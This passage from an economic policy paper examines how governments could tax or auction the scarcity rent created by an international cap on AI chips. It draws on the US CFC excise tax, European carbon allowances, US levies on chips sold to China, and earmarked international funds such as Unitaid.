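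The White House chapter, however, puts CFC production in 1995 at about 180,000 tonnes, roughly half the 1986 level and almost exactly what the 1990 amendments had originally allowed. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 1995 tax statistics, which cover only 135 million pounds (61,000 tonnes) of all the taxed chemicals combined. The chapter's chart also plots HCFC-22, an untaxed substitute, which might explain the difference if the total includes it.

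If the limits were slack in the early 1990s, the tax is an obvious suspect. According to ILSR, $1.37 was about twice the price of the product at the time, so the tax could have tripled what buyers paid. But other things were reducing demand as well:

- Makers of food packaging had given up CFC-12 by 1989, before the tax existed, because HCFC-22 would do the job.
- Electronics firms that looked for other ways to clean circuit boards often found that water or citrus solvents worked as well, and some dropped the cleaning step altogether.
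- In 1992 it became illegal to release refrigerant knowingly while repairing an appliance, and the government banned some inessential products, such as CFC party streamers.

Some of these companies might not have looked for alternatives without the tax, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the substitutes. Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, attributes the faster fall to the Clean Air Act and the chemical industry's development of substitutes.

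The later years don't settle the question either. The amount of chemicals taxed fell by 64 percent between 1993 and 1995 while the tax rate rose by 60 percent, but two other things could also explain the fall. In December 1993, EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) tightened the limits for those years, after environmental and industry groups had petitioned for a faster phase-out. Users also knew that production would end on 1 January 1996.

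By 1993, the tax and the new substitutes had probably pushed demand below the limits, so the tax was partly responsible for keeping consumption under the cap. If so, much of the $757 million it raised that year was not scarcity rent, and users who had not yet switched probably paid a good part of it through higher prices. The price that producers kept after tax would be better evidence of whether the cap was binding, since a binding cap should have held that price well above the cost of production, but the tax statistics do not record it.

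### The windfall that escaped

The largest scarcity rent came when production stopped. About 90 million American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and owners were slow to convert them. Boroshok reports that CFCs then sold at retail for $28 to $40 a pound, compared with perhaps 70 cents before tax in 1990. The tax collected less than $6 a pound.

Businesses had prepared by stockpiling between 90 million and 150 million pounds of CFCs. At $28 a pound, even the smaller amount would have been worth $2.5 billion, about as much as the tax raised from 1992 to 1995. Part of that retail price covered distribution, but much of it must have been profit for whoever had bought early. Chemical, car and packaging manufacturers held about 90 percent of the stock, most of it promised to larger companies under long-term contracts. The annual tax on stocks captured little of the profit because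 it charged only the scheduled rise in the tax rate, not the rise in market price.

High prices also attracted smugglers, who brought in an estimated 20 million pounds of CFCs and deprived the government of about $100 million a year in tax.

### From CFCs to chips

The CFC tax shows that a government can tax a capped industry without much trouble if a few firms make the product and inspectors can measure it. In 1993 only 197 businesses paid the main tax on selling or using the chemicals. IRS staff checked the returns for 1995 and found $16 million in underpaid tax, about 3 percent of the revenue. AI chips come from even fewer makers, and counting them should be no harder than measuring CFCs.

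Setting the rate for each model of chip would be harder than it was for each CFC. A pound of CFC-12 does the same damage every year, so Congress could set its ozone-depletion factor once. A tax on AI chips would presumably have to depend on performance, because otherwise makers would pack more computing power into each taxed chip. Officials would then have to revise the performance measure with every new generation.

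The American tax also relied on one legislature with authority over both domestic factories and imports. Congress could tax chips entering the United States in the same way, including those already installed in servers. But it would need Taiwan's help, or leverage over the American companies that design the chips, to tax those that TSMC makes in Taiwan for customers in other countries.

The CFC stockpiles also point to a problem for a chip tax. Once governments began negotiating a cap, buyers would have reason to order chips early, and the chips already in data centres would gain value when the cap took effect. A tax on new production would not capture that gain. Chips are less suited to hoarding than refrigerant, though, because newer models make them obsolete within a few years.

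The biggest difference between CFCs and AI chips is that substitutes for CFCs were already arriving. They shrank the windfall, made the cap easier to obey and gave taxed customers an alternative. Anyone who wants to train a large AI model has no comparable substitute for AI chips. Better software gets more work out of each chip, but that may make buyers willing to pay more for one. The rent from a chip cap could therefore grow for years, and a tax with a fixed schedule like the one for CFCs might fall further behind it.

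Substitutes also reduced opposition from the companies that paid the tax. Du Pont spent more than $30 million on alternatives to CFCs in 1988 and planned to sell them to many of the same customers. Nvidia would have no replacement to sell, so it would have more reason to fight the cap and the tax.

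## Which charge could collect the rent from AI chips?

The US tax on CFCs followed a schedule that Congress fixed in advance, and it fell far behind the market price once production stopped. Governments that capped AI chips could copy that tax, auction permits, or take a share of producers' profits. A treaty can oblige its members to collect any of these charges, but each member's legislature has to enact it. In the United States, an auction would need as clear a statute as a tax, since the EPA could not safely auction CFC quotas without one. A profit levy also has to fit existing tax treaties, which usually stop a country from taxing a foreign company's business profits unless the company has a fixed place of business there.

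### When demand changes

Officials have to choose the rate of an excise tax before they know the rent. In the running example, 3 million chips cost $20,000 each and sell for $70,000, so the right rate is $50,000. Suppose officials choose that rate and demand then surprises them, so that every buyer will pay $20,000 more or less for a chip than expected. With competing sellers, the three charges would raise these sums in a year:

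| | Weak demand | Expected demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip at the cap | $30,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Excise tax of $50,000 | $50 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Permit auction | $90 billion | $150 billion | $210 billion |
| 60 percent levy on pure profit | $54 billion | $90 billion | $126 billion |

The excise tax leaves permit holders with $20,000 a chip when demand is strong and cuts output when demand is weak. In the weak case, a chip has to sell for $70,000 to cover cost and tax, and buyers want only 1 million chips at that price.

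In an auction, makers state how many permits they want at each price, and the government sells all 3 million at the highest price at which makers still want that many. A maker that expects to sell a chip for $50,000 more than it costs to make will bid up to $50,000, since otherwise a rival gets the permit. Officials don't need to know a chip's price or cost. But if the government sells a year's permits in January and demand jumps in March, the winners keep the gain, so more frequent auctions would capture more of it.

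### Free permits in Europe

A government that caps something valuable and gives the permits away can hand companies a windfall, as happened in the European Union's carbon market. From 2005, power companies needed an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and governments gave them most of their allowances for free. The companies still raised electricity prices, because each allowance they used was one they could have sold. The economists Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch generators were passing on between 60 and 100 percent of the allowance price to their customers, and most of that was windfall profit.

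Since 2013 most European power companies have had to buy their allowances, largely at auction. Chip makers with free permits would be in the same position as those companies before 2013. They would charge $70,000 for a chip whether or not they had paid for the permit.

But the auctions did not recover all of the windfall, because nuclear and hydroelectric plants also earned the higher electricity price and never needed allowances. Owners of chips installed before a cap would be in the same position.

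### An auction needs rivals

An auction of chip permits might have very few bidders, unlike Europe's carbon market, which has thousands of participants. A lone bidder would pay only the reserve price, the minimum the government will accept.

Two bidders may raise little more money for the government than one, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose each can make 2 million chips. If both bid for 2 million permits, their combined demand of 4 million pushes the price up to $50,000, which leaves them no profit. But if one of them asks for only 1 million, there are enough permits for both and the price stays at the reserve. With no reserve price, the company that held back makes $50 billion and its rival makes $100 billion. Holding back is more profitable because asking for more permits raises the price of every permit the company buys.

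A high reserve price would help, but officials would have to guess the rent to set it, as they would with an excise tax. A single seller facing a reserve price of $40,000 would buy only 2 million permits, just as it would cut output under a tax of that size.

The government could instead let cloud companies bid for the right to buy chips, which would bring in more bidders. This would collect the rent only if chip makers compete. A dominant maker could charge the winners $70,000 a chip, so the right to buy one would be worth almost nothing. Singapore can collect the rent on car permits from buyers because many manufacturers compete to sell them cars. AI chips have so few makers that an auction alone would probably be a poor way to collect the rent.

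### Measuring and hiding profit

A levy on pure profit suits a dominant seller better, because it gives the seller no reason to cut output. It also adjusts to demand. But pure profit is hard to measure. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, gives revenue of $215.9 billion and operating income of $130.4 billion for the year to January 2026. No cap existed then, so none of that income was scarcity rent from a cap. A levy introduced with a cap would also tax monopoly rent and the return on past research unless it exempted profit up to some baseline from earlier years.

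Many deductions also reduce the ordinary tax base. Nvidia's income tax expense that year was about 15 percent of its pre-tax income, below the US federal rate of 21 percent. *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper (Ramzanali 2026), cites an estimate that Nvidia received $6.8 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

Companies can also move profit between countries through transfer pricing, the prices that parts of the same company charge each other. A designer could place its patents in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have the American parent pay to use them. Governments could limit this by adding up the company's worldwide profit, so that internal payments cancel out, and dividing the total among themselves in proportion to sales in each country. Companies can also relocate patents or a head office far more easily than a chip factory, so a charge on each chip leaving the factory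 is harder to escape than a charge on profit.

Bundling would undermine any charge based on the price of a chip. A seller could lower that price and charge more for the networking equipment or software that comes with it. Nvidia's networking revenue grew by 142 percent in the year to January 2026, against 59 percent for computing. When Nvidia sells several products together, it divides the total according to what each would sell for alone, and estimates that price where none exists. Nvidia also reports investing $17.5 billion that year in private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that buy its products. Such a company could accept a lower price for its chips in return for cheaper shares in the customer.

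A fixed sum per chip and a permit requirement both avoid this problem, but a fixed sum shrinks relative to the price as chips become more expensive. The average value of a digital processing unit imported into the United States from Mexico rose three and a half times between 2019 and 2025, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. A fixed charge set in 2019 would have fallen to less than a third of its original share of the price by 2025.

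Combining two of the charges would raise more than either alone. In the running example, a single seller still makes 3 million chips if the government charges $20,000 for each, which brings in $60 billion. The seller has $90 billion of pure profit left, and a 60 percent levy on that adds $54 billion. The total is $114 billion, compared with at most $80 billion from any excise tax alone. If the seller hid half of its profit, the government would still collect $87 billion.

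### What Washington has charged for chips sold to China

The United States has already tried to take a share of the revenue from AI chips whose sale it restricts. Its export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so permission to sell to them has scarcity value even without a cap on world output.

In April 2025 the US government blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable chip from AMD. On 6 August President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive agreed that the company would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales, and the government issued licences two days later. AMD accepted the same terms. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, reports that Trump first asked for 20 percent and cites a Wall Street estimate that the arrangement would bring in about $2 billion.

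It brought in very little, if anything. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the licences, so 15 percent would have been about $9 million, and it is unclear whether Nvidia paid even that.

The arrangement was also on weak legal ground. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Calling the payment voluntary is unconvincing if a company can't get a licence without it. The payment would also be hard to defend as a fee for a service. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the exporter's use of the harbour. A share of chip revenue has the same defect, and the export control law of 2018 separately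 forbids fees for processing licence applications.

The ban would not rule out a tax on all chips made in the United States. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese made for export, because the tax applied equally to cheese sold domestically. But such a tax would not cover the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

The Trump administration's second attempt was a 25 percent tariff, imposed in January 2026 on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It relied on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Nvidia's licence to sell H200s to China requires an inspection in the United States first, so the chips travel there from Taiwan, incur the tariff, and leave again. Importers can usually reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on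 advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) notes that the proclamation forbids such refunds.

The tariff exempts most chips that stay in the country, including those for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, public bodies, and most consumer and industrial uses. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) makes a good case that the tariff is in effect an export tax, because with these exemptions and no refunds, most of the charge falls on exported chips. Even so, Nvidia has little reason to challenge the tariff in court, because it needs the government's permission to sell in China.

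In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. An importing state can evidently eliminate the rent on chips by refusing to let them in.

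A 25 percent tariff on that quarter's sales would come to about $600 million, or less if the importer declared a value below the final price. The true figure could also be much higher, because Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. At $31,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, those chips would be worth over $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales. If they all passed through American customs, the duty could have exceeded $4 billion. These figures are calculated from sales and stocks, so actual receipts may differ.

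The exemption for American data centres matters far more for revenue. In the first half of 2026, processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the country almost free of the duty, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25 percent charge on them would have raised nearly $36 billion if importers had still bought as many. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of the data-centre chip market by 1 July. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported that the department had not published it by late August, and the exemption was still under review in October. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said a broader tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United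 States.

CCIA warns that extending the tariff to data centres would cost the country $180 billion a year in lost investment and output. It models a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers as a 15.6 percent tax on building a data centre, apparently assuming that buyers would pay all of the tariff. But CCIA also argues that suppliers cannot keep up with demand. If so, sellers would probably absorb part of the tariff, though they could also send more chips to other countries.

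### Taxes on AI at home

Ramzanali lists 34 taxes that American cities, states or the federal government could impose, without recommending any one of them. They include taxes on data centres' property, electricity and receipts, on AI companies' revenue, on windfall profits, and on tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes), as well as a chip tariff or export fee. Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, takes up the same debate. In the earlier *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complained that lawmakers were choosing between taxes before deciding what a tax was for.

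In August 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed taxing data centres' gross revenue at a low single-digit rate to help affected workers and communities. This is far from a tax on rent, since a 3 percent charge on revenue would take more than the whole profit of an operator with a 2 percent margin. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel 2026) criticises this kind of result. A token tax has the further problem of defining a token. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks how anyone would identify one token when software can divide and rearrange them endlessly.

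None of these is a tax on scarcity rent, because none comes with a cap, and their bases don't follow the gap between a chip's price and its cost. Better software could double the tokens from each chip, and so double a tax on tokens, while the chip's price stayed the same. A windfall profits tax comes closest, but it would also tax monopoly rent.

With a cap in place, however, some of these taxes would collect part of the rent. If every country taxed data centres at a rate that came to $10,000 per new chip over its life, buyers would pay $60,000 for a chip instead of $70,000, and a permit would be worth $40,000 instead of $50,000. The tax would also apply to chips installed before the cap. A country that imposed it alone would lose some of its data centres, a risk the Tax Foundation raises about current American proposals.

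### Which state should collect

A single chip might involve an American designer, a Taiwanese factory, a data centre in a third country and a Chinese customer. Any of their governments could claim the right to tax it.

The state where the chips are made is best placed to count them, since so few factories make them. But taxing them there would give Taiwan most of the money, and Taiwan would have to agree to pass it on through an arrangement outside the treaty. The state where the chips are designed could tax its companies' profits wherever the chips go, but this favours the United States, and companies could use transfer pricing to reduce the tax they owe. Taxing chips at import would give non-producing states a share only if they have data centres, and importers would send chips wherever the tax was lowest.

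The place of use is even harder to pin down. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the H200s Washington licensed for Chinese companies had to stay outside mainland China. Revenue from a tax on use would go to the country hosting those chips if the agreement defined the place of use by the chip's location, and to China if it used the home country of the company using the chip.

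The simplest answer is to collect the charge at the factory and decide separately who gets the money. An importing state would then charge only the difference between the agreed rate and what the chip's maker had already paid. If the rate were $50,000 and the factory's government had taken $20,000, the importer would owe $30,000. This would prevent double taxation and remove most of the gain from undercutting the agreed rate, because a factory's government that charged less would lose the difference to importing states. Fixed national quotas would also help, since a state with low taxes could not attract production beyond its quota.

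Members would also have to give up separate charges on the same chips. If an international body auctioned the permits, an import tax of $10,000 per chip in every member state would lower bids by the same amount and move $30 billion a year from the common fund to national treasuries.

About 140 countries agreed in 2021 on a similar top-up rule for corporate income tax. If a large multinational pays less than 15 percent in one country, other countries may collect the difference. In January 2026 the United States won an exemption from the main top-up taxes for multinationals based there. A similar exemption from a chip levy would cover Nvidia.

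## How much money could a cap make available?

The $150 billion rent in the running example comes from invented prices. We can estimate the rent for the real industry by multiplying the number of chips the cap allows by the gap between price and production cost, then subtracting what governments could not collect. Nvidia reports its revenue and margins but not the number of chips it sells, so it is easier to start from revenue, which is quantity times price.

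### What the chip companies earn today

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Net income is a poor measure of the gap between price and cost because it is calculated after income tax and includes gains on shares in other companies, which came to $7.8 billion in the previous quarter.

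Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is a closer measure. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent, so about $25 of every $100 in sales went on production. Another $8 went on research, administration and other operating expenses, which left $67 of operating profit. Data-centre products (AI chips and the equipment sold with them) brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue.

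Nvidia's suppliers also have high margins. TSMC had a gross margin of 66.4 percent and an operating margin of 58.7 percent in the quarter to September (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). SK hynix, a South Korean maker of high-bandwidth memory, earned an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the same quarter, or 80 percent of its revenue (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Both companies' figures cover their whole business, including chips for phones and ordinary servers.

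Adding these companies' revenues to Nvidia's would count the same money twice, because Nvidia pays its suppliers out of its own sales. But their margins mean that the true cost of making a chip is below Nvidia's $25. As an invented example, suppose $8 of the $25 goes to memory makers and $8 to TSMC. At the operating margins above, about $11 of the $25 is suppliers' profit, and the true cost is $14. The actual split also changes over time. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* reports that Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall to 71.5 percent in the quarter to January because memory prices had risen sharply.

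Estimates for single chips give an even lower cost. In 2023, analysts at the investment bank Raymond James estimated that an H100 cost about $3,320 to make, when it sold for $25,000 or more. That excludes the boards, cooling and networking in the systems Nvidia now sells. In its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, Nvidia expects 1.5 million processors at a planned site in Ohio to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or $100,000 to $133,000 per processor, including the equipment around it. If production costs are a quarter of that revenue, each processor and its equipment cost $25,000 to $33,000 to make.

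A cost of one quarter of the price is therefore a cautious assumption, and it probably understates the gap.

### What halving output would do

Let today's revenue be 100 and production cost 25, which leaves a margin of 75. Now suppose a cap halves the number of chips. How far the price rises depends on the elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is the same at every price, halving output multiplies the price by

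2^(1/ε).

| Elasticity | Price, as a multiple of today's | Revenue | Production cost | Total margin | Margin at today's price | Scarcity rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 134.6 | 12.5 | 122.1 | 37.5 | 84.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 79.4 | 12.5 | 66.9 | 37.5 | 29.4 |

The last two columns divide the total margin after the cap. Chip makers already earn 75 on 100 of sales, so they would earn 37.5 on half as many chips at today's price. The rest of the margin comes from the price increase and is the scarcity rent.

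The 37.5 is mostly monopoly rent, though it also has to pay for research, and part of it comes from the current shortage of chips and memory.

With an elasticity of 1.5, the cap creates a scarcity rent of 29.4 but removes 37.5 of existing margin, so the total falls from 75 to about 67. If elasticity is above the break-even value of about 1.24, halving output leaves less money in the industry than before, and a government that already taxed chip profits heavily could lose revenue by agreeing to the cap.

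### How elastic is demand for AI chips?

These elasticities are assumptions. The evidence on the real figure is indirect, and it points both ways.

Nvidia's pricing suggests that demand is fairly elastic. A company that maximises its profit sets its price so that its margin, as a share of the price, equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand. Nvidia's margin of 75 percent therefore implies an elasticity of 1.33, at which halving output would reduce its gross profit from 75 to 72 percent of current revenue. If the elasticity were 0.7, Nvidia could raise its gross profit by more than 60 percent by selling half as many chips.

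But 1.33 would be the elasticity of demand for Nvidia's chips, and demand for all AI chips is probably less elastic. If Nvidia alone doubled its prices, some customers would switch to AMD's chips or Google's accelerators. A cap on every maker would remove that option. Nvidia may also be charging less than its customers would pay, to keep their goodwill, in which case its margin is weak evidence about demand.

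The current shortage supports that second possibility, because customers would not be requesting more than suppliers could deliver if prices cleared the market. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent for the next fiscal year and said that supply limited the forecast. SK hynix said in October that customers were requesting more than twice the memory it could deliver, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

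Memory is also the closest real test of what buyers will pay when supply can't keep up. SK hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year. Memory factories take years to build, so most of that increase presumably came from higher prices. Buyers evidently can pay several times more for a scarce component of an AI system. But this doesn't measure the elasticity, because demand was growing at the same time and memory is only part of the cost of a system. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* provides weaker evidence of the same kind. It reports that some customers had been told to expect AI servers to cost over 15 percent more, and that there was little sign of spending slowing.

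Demand should become more elastic as buyers have time to adjust. Some memory customers are already asking for stacks with fewer layers, which SK hynix attributes to the shortage. An elasticity of 1 seems a reasonable middle assumption, but it is a guess.

### What governments could not collect

The price may at first rise less than the table implies, because chips made before the cap would keep running. Suppose output has doubled every year. The chips from all earlier years then add up to this year's output, so halving this year's output reduces the world's stock by only a quarter. If output would have doubled again the next year but the cap stays at the same level, the stock is then half of what it would have been. The shortage grows over time, though buyers who foresee it might bid up prices early.

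Substitutes would reduce the rent too. Companies could link gaming processors together if the cap left them out, or keep old chips for longer. More efficient software could raise or lower the rent, because companies would need fewer chips but might pay more for each one.

Smuggled chips and chips from undeclared factories escape the charge and lower the price of legal chips. With an elasticity of 1, illegal chips equal to a tenth of legal output would lower the price from 2 times today's level to about 1.8 times. The scarcity rent on legal chips, and with it the money available to the fund, would fall by 18 percent, nearly twice the 10 percent that illegal chips add to supply.

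Long-term contracts would make some of the rent unavailable for a few years. SK hynix has agreements with 14 large cloud companies that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Contracts normally last five years, and prices follow the market only within agreed limits. If chip makers sold on similar terms, customers with old contracts would keep much of the rent.

Contracts also create a one-off cost. As of July, Nvidia had committed to buy $87 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, but producing half of its current output would need only about $58 billion a year. Its total supply commitments have since grown from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. Memory makers could switch some of their factories to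 ordinary memory, which is also scarce, but Nvidia would probably demand compensation for the rest.

Finally, governments already tax chip makers' profits. Nvidia's effective income tax rate was 16.5 percent in the quarter to July. If a cap halved output and a levy took the whole scarcity rent, chip makers' margin would fall from $75 to $37.50 for every $100 of today's revenue. At Nvidia's tax rate, governments would then lose about $6 in income tax for every $100 of today's revenue. Most of that loss would fall on the United States, while the levy might go to an international fund.

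### A low, a middle and a high estimate

The three estimates below are for a year in which a cap halves the number of chips sold. The middle one starts from $430 billion of sales, four times Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. That revenue includes networking equipment but omits chips from Google, AMD, Huawei and others, so these errors partly cancel.

The low estimate starts from $300 billion, the annual rate in the quarter to April 2026. Demand could fall back to that level if investors lost confidence in AI, or if the treaty also banned large training runs. Some demand already depends on Nvidia's credit. Nvidia writes that many AI developers and cloud companies are growing faster than their balance sheets can support, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a site that OpenAI will lease. The high estimate starts from $650 billion. Morningstar derives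 nearly $700 billion in total revenue from Nvidia's forecast for the next fiscal year, and roughly $650 billion of that would come from data centres.

Each percentage in the table applies to what is left after the row above it. Nobody has measured these losses for AI chips, and the percentages are guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales without a cap | $300 billion | $430 billion | $650 billion |
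| Elasticity of demand | 1.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Scarcity rent when output halves | $88 billion | $215 billion | $550 billion |
| Lost to old chips, substitutes and better software | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Lost to smuggling and undeclared factories | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Kept by customers with old contracts | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Missed through cautious rates and tax avoidance | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| **Collected by the levy** | **$18 billion** | **$93 billion** | **$402 billion** |
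| Income tax lost on chip makers' profits | $19 billion | $27 billion | $40 billion |
| Net gain to all governments | −$1 billion | $66 billion | $362 billion |

In the low case, a fund could receive $18 billion a year from the levy, but national treasuries would lose slightly more than that in income tax because of the cap. The true net figure might be a few billion dollars higher, because companies would pay income tax on the rent they kept. But the table leaves out the tax that South Korea and Taiwan would lose on their suppliers' profits.

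The high case requires buyers to spend about $875 billion a year on half as many chips. That is more than twice what Nvidia's data-centre customers spend now, so AI companies would probably have to be earning far more from their products by then.

Several assumptions contribute to the width of the range. In the middle case, changing only the elasticity produces revenue of $55 billion to $157 billion, and changing only the four percentages produces $43 billion to $157 billion. Revenue also depends on how tight governments make the cap, and a cap that halves output may not raise the most money.

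Governments could collect more by taxing the margin that chip makers already earn. In the middle case, about $161 billion of that margin would remain under the cap. Subtracting Nvidia's operating expenses of about $37 billion a year leaves $124 billion, and a 60 percent levy on that would raise up to $75 billion. But that money is monopoly rent, which governments could tax today without any cap.

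### How that compares with existing funds

Even the low estimate of $18 billion is large compared with existing international funds. It would be more than 50 times the annual budget of the Multilateral Fund, which has $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $320 million a year. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, has pledges of roughly $10 billion for 2024 to 2027, or $2.5 billion a year. The middle estimate of $93 billion would be a little under half of the roughly $212 billion in official development aid that rich countries gave in 2024.

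The losses are even larger. If demand has an elasticity of 1 and the price doubles, buyers lose the equivalent of about 69 percent of their previous spending. In the middle case, that is nearly $300 billion a year, before subtracting any rent they keep through old contracts. Chip makers lose another $161 billion of existing margin. A levy that collected $93 billion could repay about a fifth of these combined losses if governments spent none of it on inspections or on keeping states in the agreement.

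## Have earmarked international levies delivered money?

The estimates so far cover only the collection of the levy. The money must also reach a fund, and keep reaching it after the politicians who promised it leave office. Governments have set up earmarked levies on air tickets, carbon credits and oil imports, and have spent years negotiating one on ships' emissions. Each case shows who collects the money, who can refuse, how much arrived compared with what governments promised, and who controls the spending.

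### Air tickets

Unitaid pays for drugs and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poorer countries. Brazil, Chile, France, Norway and the United Kingdom founded it in 2006, and the World Health Organization hosts it in Geneva. Its main source of money was to be a small levy on air tickets. France began charging it on 1 July 2006. Passengers leaving a French airport paid between €1 and €10 for a flight within Europe and between €4 and €40 for a longer one, depending on class.

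Under the airline-ticket levy, participating countries agreed to coordinate their own taxes and pass on the proceeds, rather than create an international tax (Brookings, 2016). A country could therefore refuse by doing nothing, and most did. France invited more than 100 countries to a conference in Paris in February 2006, according to *Solidarity Tax*, a paper from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Transport & Environment reported at the time that thirteen agreed to charge the levy and another 25 agreed to contribute in other ways. Leading Group's *Information sheet on the airline-ticket levy* (2023) lists only nine countries that charged it: France, Cameroon, Chile, the Republic of the Congo, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea. The United Kingdom, one of the original thirteen, paid out of its ordinary budget instead.

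Of the nine countries with a ticket levy, only France has contributed much to Unitaid. Unitaid's *Audited financial statements* (2025) put core contributions from 2006 to 2024 at about $4 billion. France gave 59 percent of that, and the other eight gave less than 4 percent between them. The United Kingdom, which is not one of the nine, gave 22 percent. Unitaid does not separate levy money from budget money, so France's share is the best available guide to the levy's importance. That share rose from 57 percent of core contributions up to 2019 to 74 percent in 2024, but only because other donors cut their contributions faster than France did. Total core contributions fell from an average of nearly $240 million a year up to 2019 to $126 million in 2024.

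The levy itself worked well in France. It raised between €162 million and €175 million a year in its early years, compared with the €200 million President Jacques Chirac had hoped for. Neither a government review nor the French Court of Audit found any loss of air traffic, which is unsurprising because 72 percent of passengers paid €1. Airlines had to collect the levy, although they objected that their passengers should not have to pay for social programmes unrelated to aviation.

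The earmark was less durable than the tax. From 2010 France counted the levy towards its official aid, so a government could cut other aid by the same amount. According to Coordination SUD, a network of French aid charities, from 2017 France capped the aid money from the ticket levy and a tax on share trading at a combined €738 million a year, however much the two taxes raised. A reform of budget law then required any body with a tax reserved for it to have legal personality and a mission linked to that tax. The fund that received the levy met neither condition, and the finance law for 2025 abolished the fund, according to Canévet and Daubet's (2026) report to the French Senate, *L'aide publique au développement de la France en matière de santé*.

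All the proceeds of France's airline ticket levy now go into the general budget, according to Focus 2030's *France’s draft 2026 Finance Bill*. The law that ended the earmark also nearly tripled the levy on an economy ticket within Europe, from €2.63 to €7.40, yet French payments to Unitaid have fallen by 22 percent.

Losing the earmark may not have caused that fall. France was cutting aid generally, and it reduced its contribution to the much larger Global Fund, which fights the same three diseases, by 58 percent. But an earmark is supposed to protect money when budgets are tight, and this one ended just as budgets tightened. Carter had warned in *Micro levies for global public goods* (2015) that such levies remained vulnerable to domestic politics.

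Some members of parliament tried to restore it. Gouffier Valente, Berville and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement n° I-1539 (Rect)*, proposed reserving €738 million of the ticket tax for the French development agency, which does have legal personality, but the amendment lapsed. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, proposed ending the €85 million a year that France gives Unitaid because France was paying 56 percent of the total, a share that was high because few countries had adopted the levy.

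France decides how much it sends to Unitaid but has little formal control over how Unitaid spends it. France has one of the 13 seats on the board, alongside other donors, an African representative and groups that speak for patients.

### Carbon credits

The Adaptation Fund pays for projects that help developing countries cope with climate change, and its levy bypassed national treasuries. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, a project in a developing country could earn one credit for each tonne of emissions it cut. Its owners could sell the credits to governments and companies in rich countries that had to meet emissions limits. The UN body that issued the credits kept 2 percent of them, and the World Bank sold these for the Fund. Project owners could not refuse to pay, because they never received those credits, and no parliament had to vote on the money each year. A board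 on which developing countries hold most of the seats decides how to spend the money.

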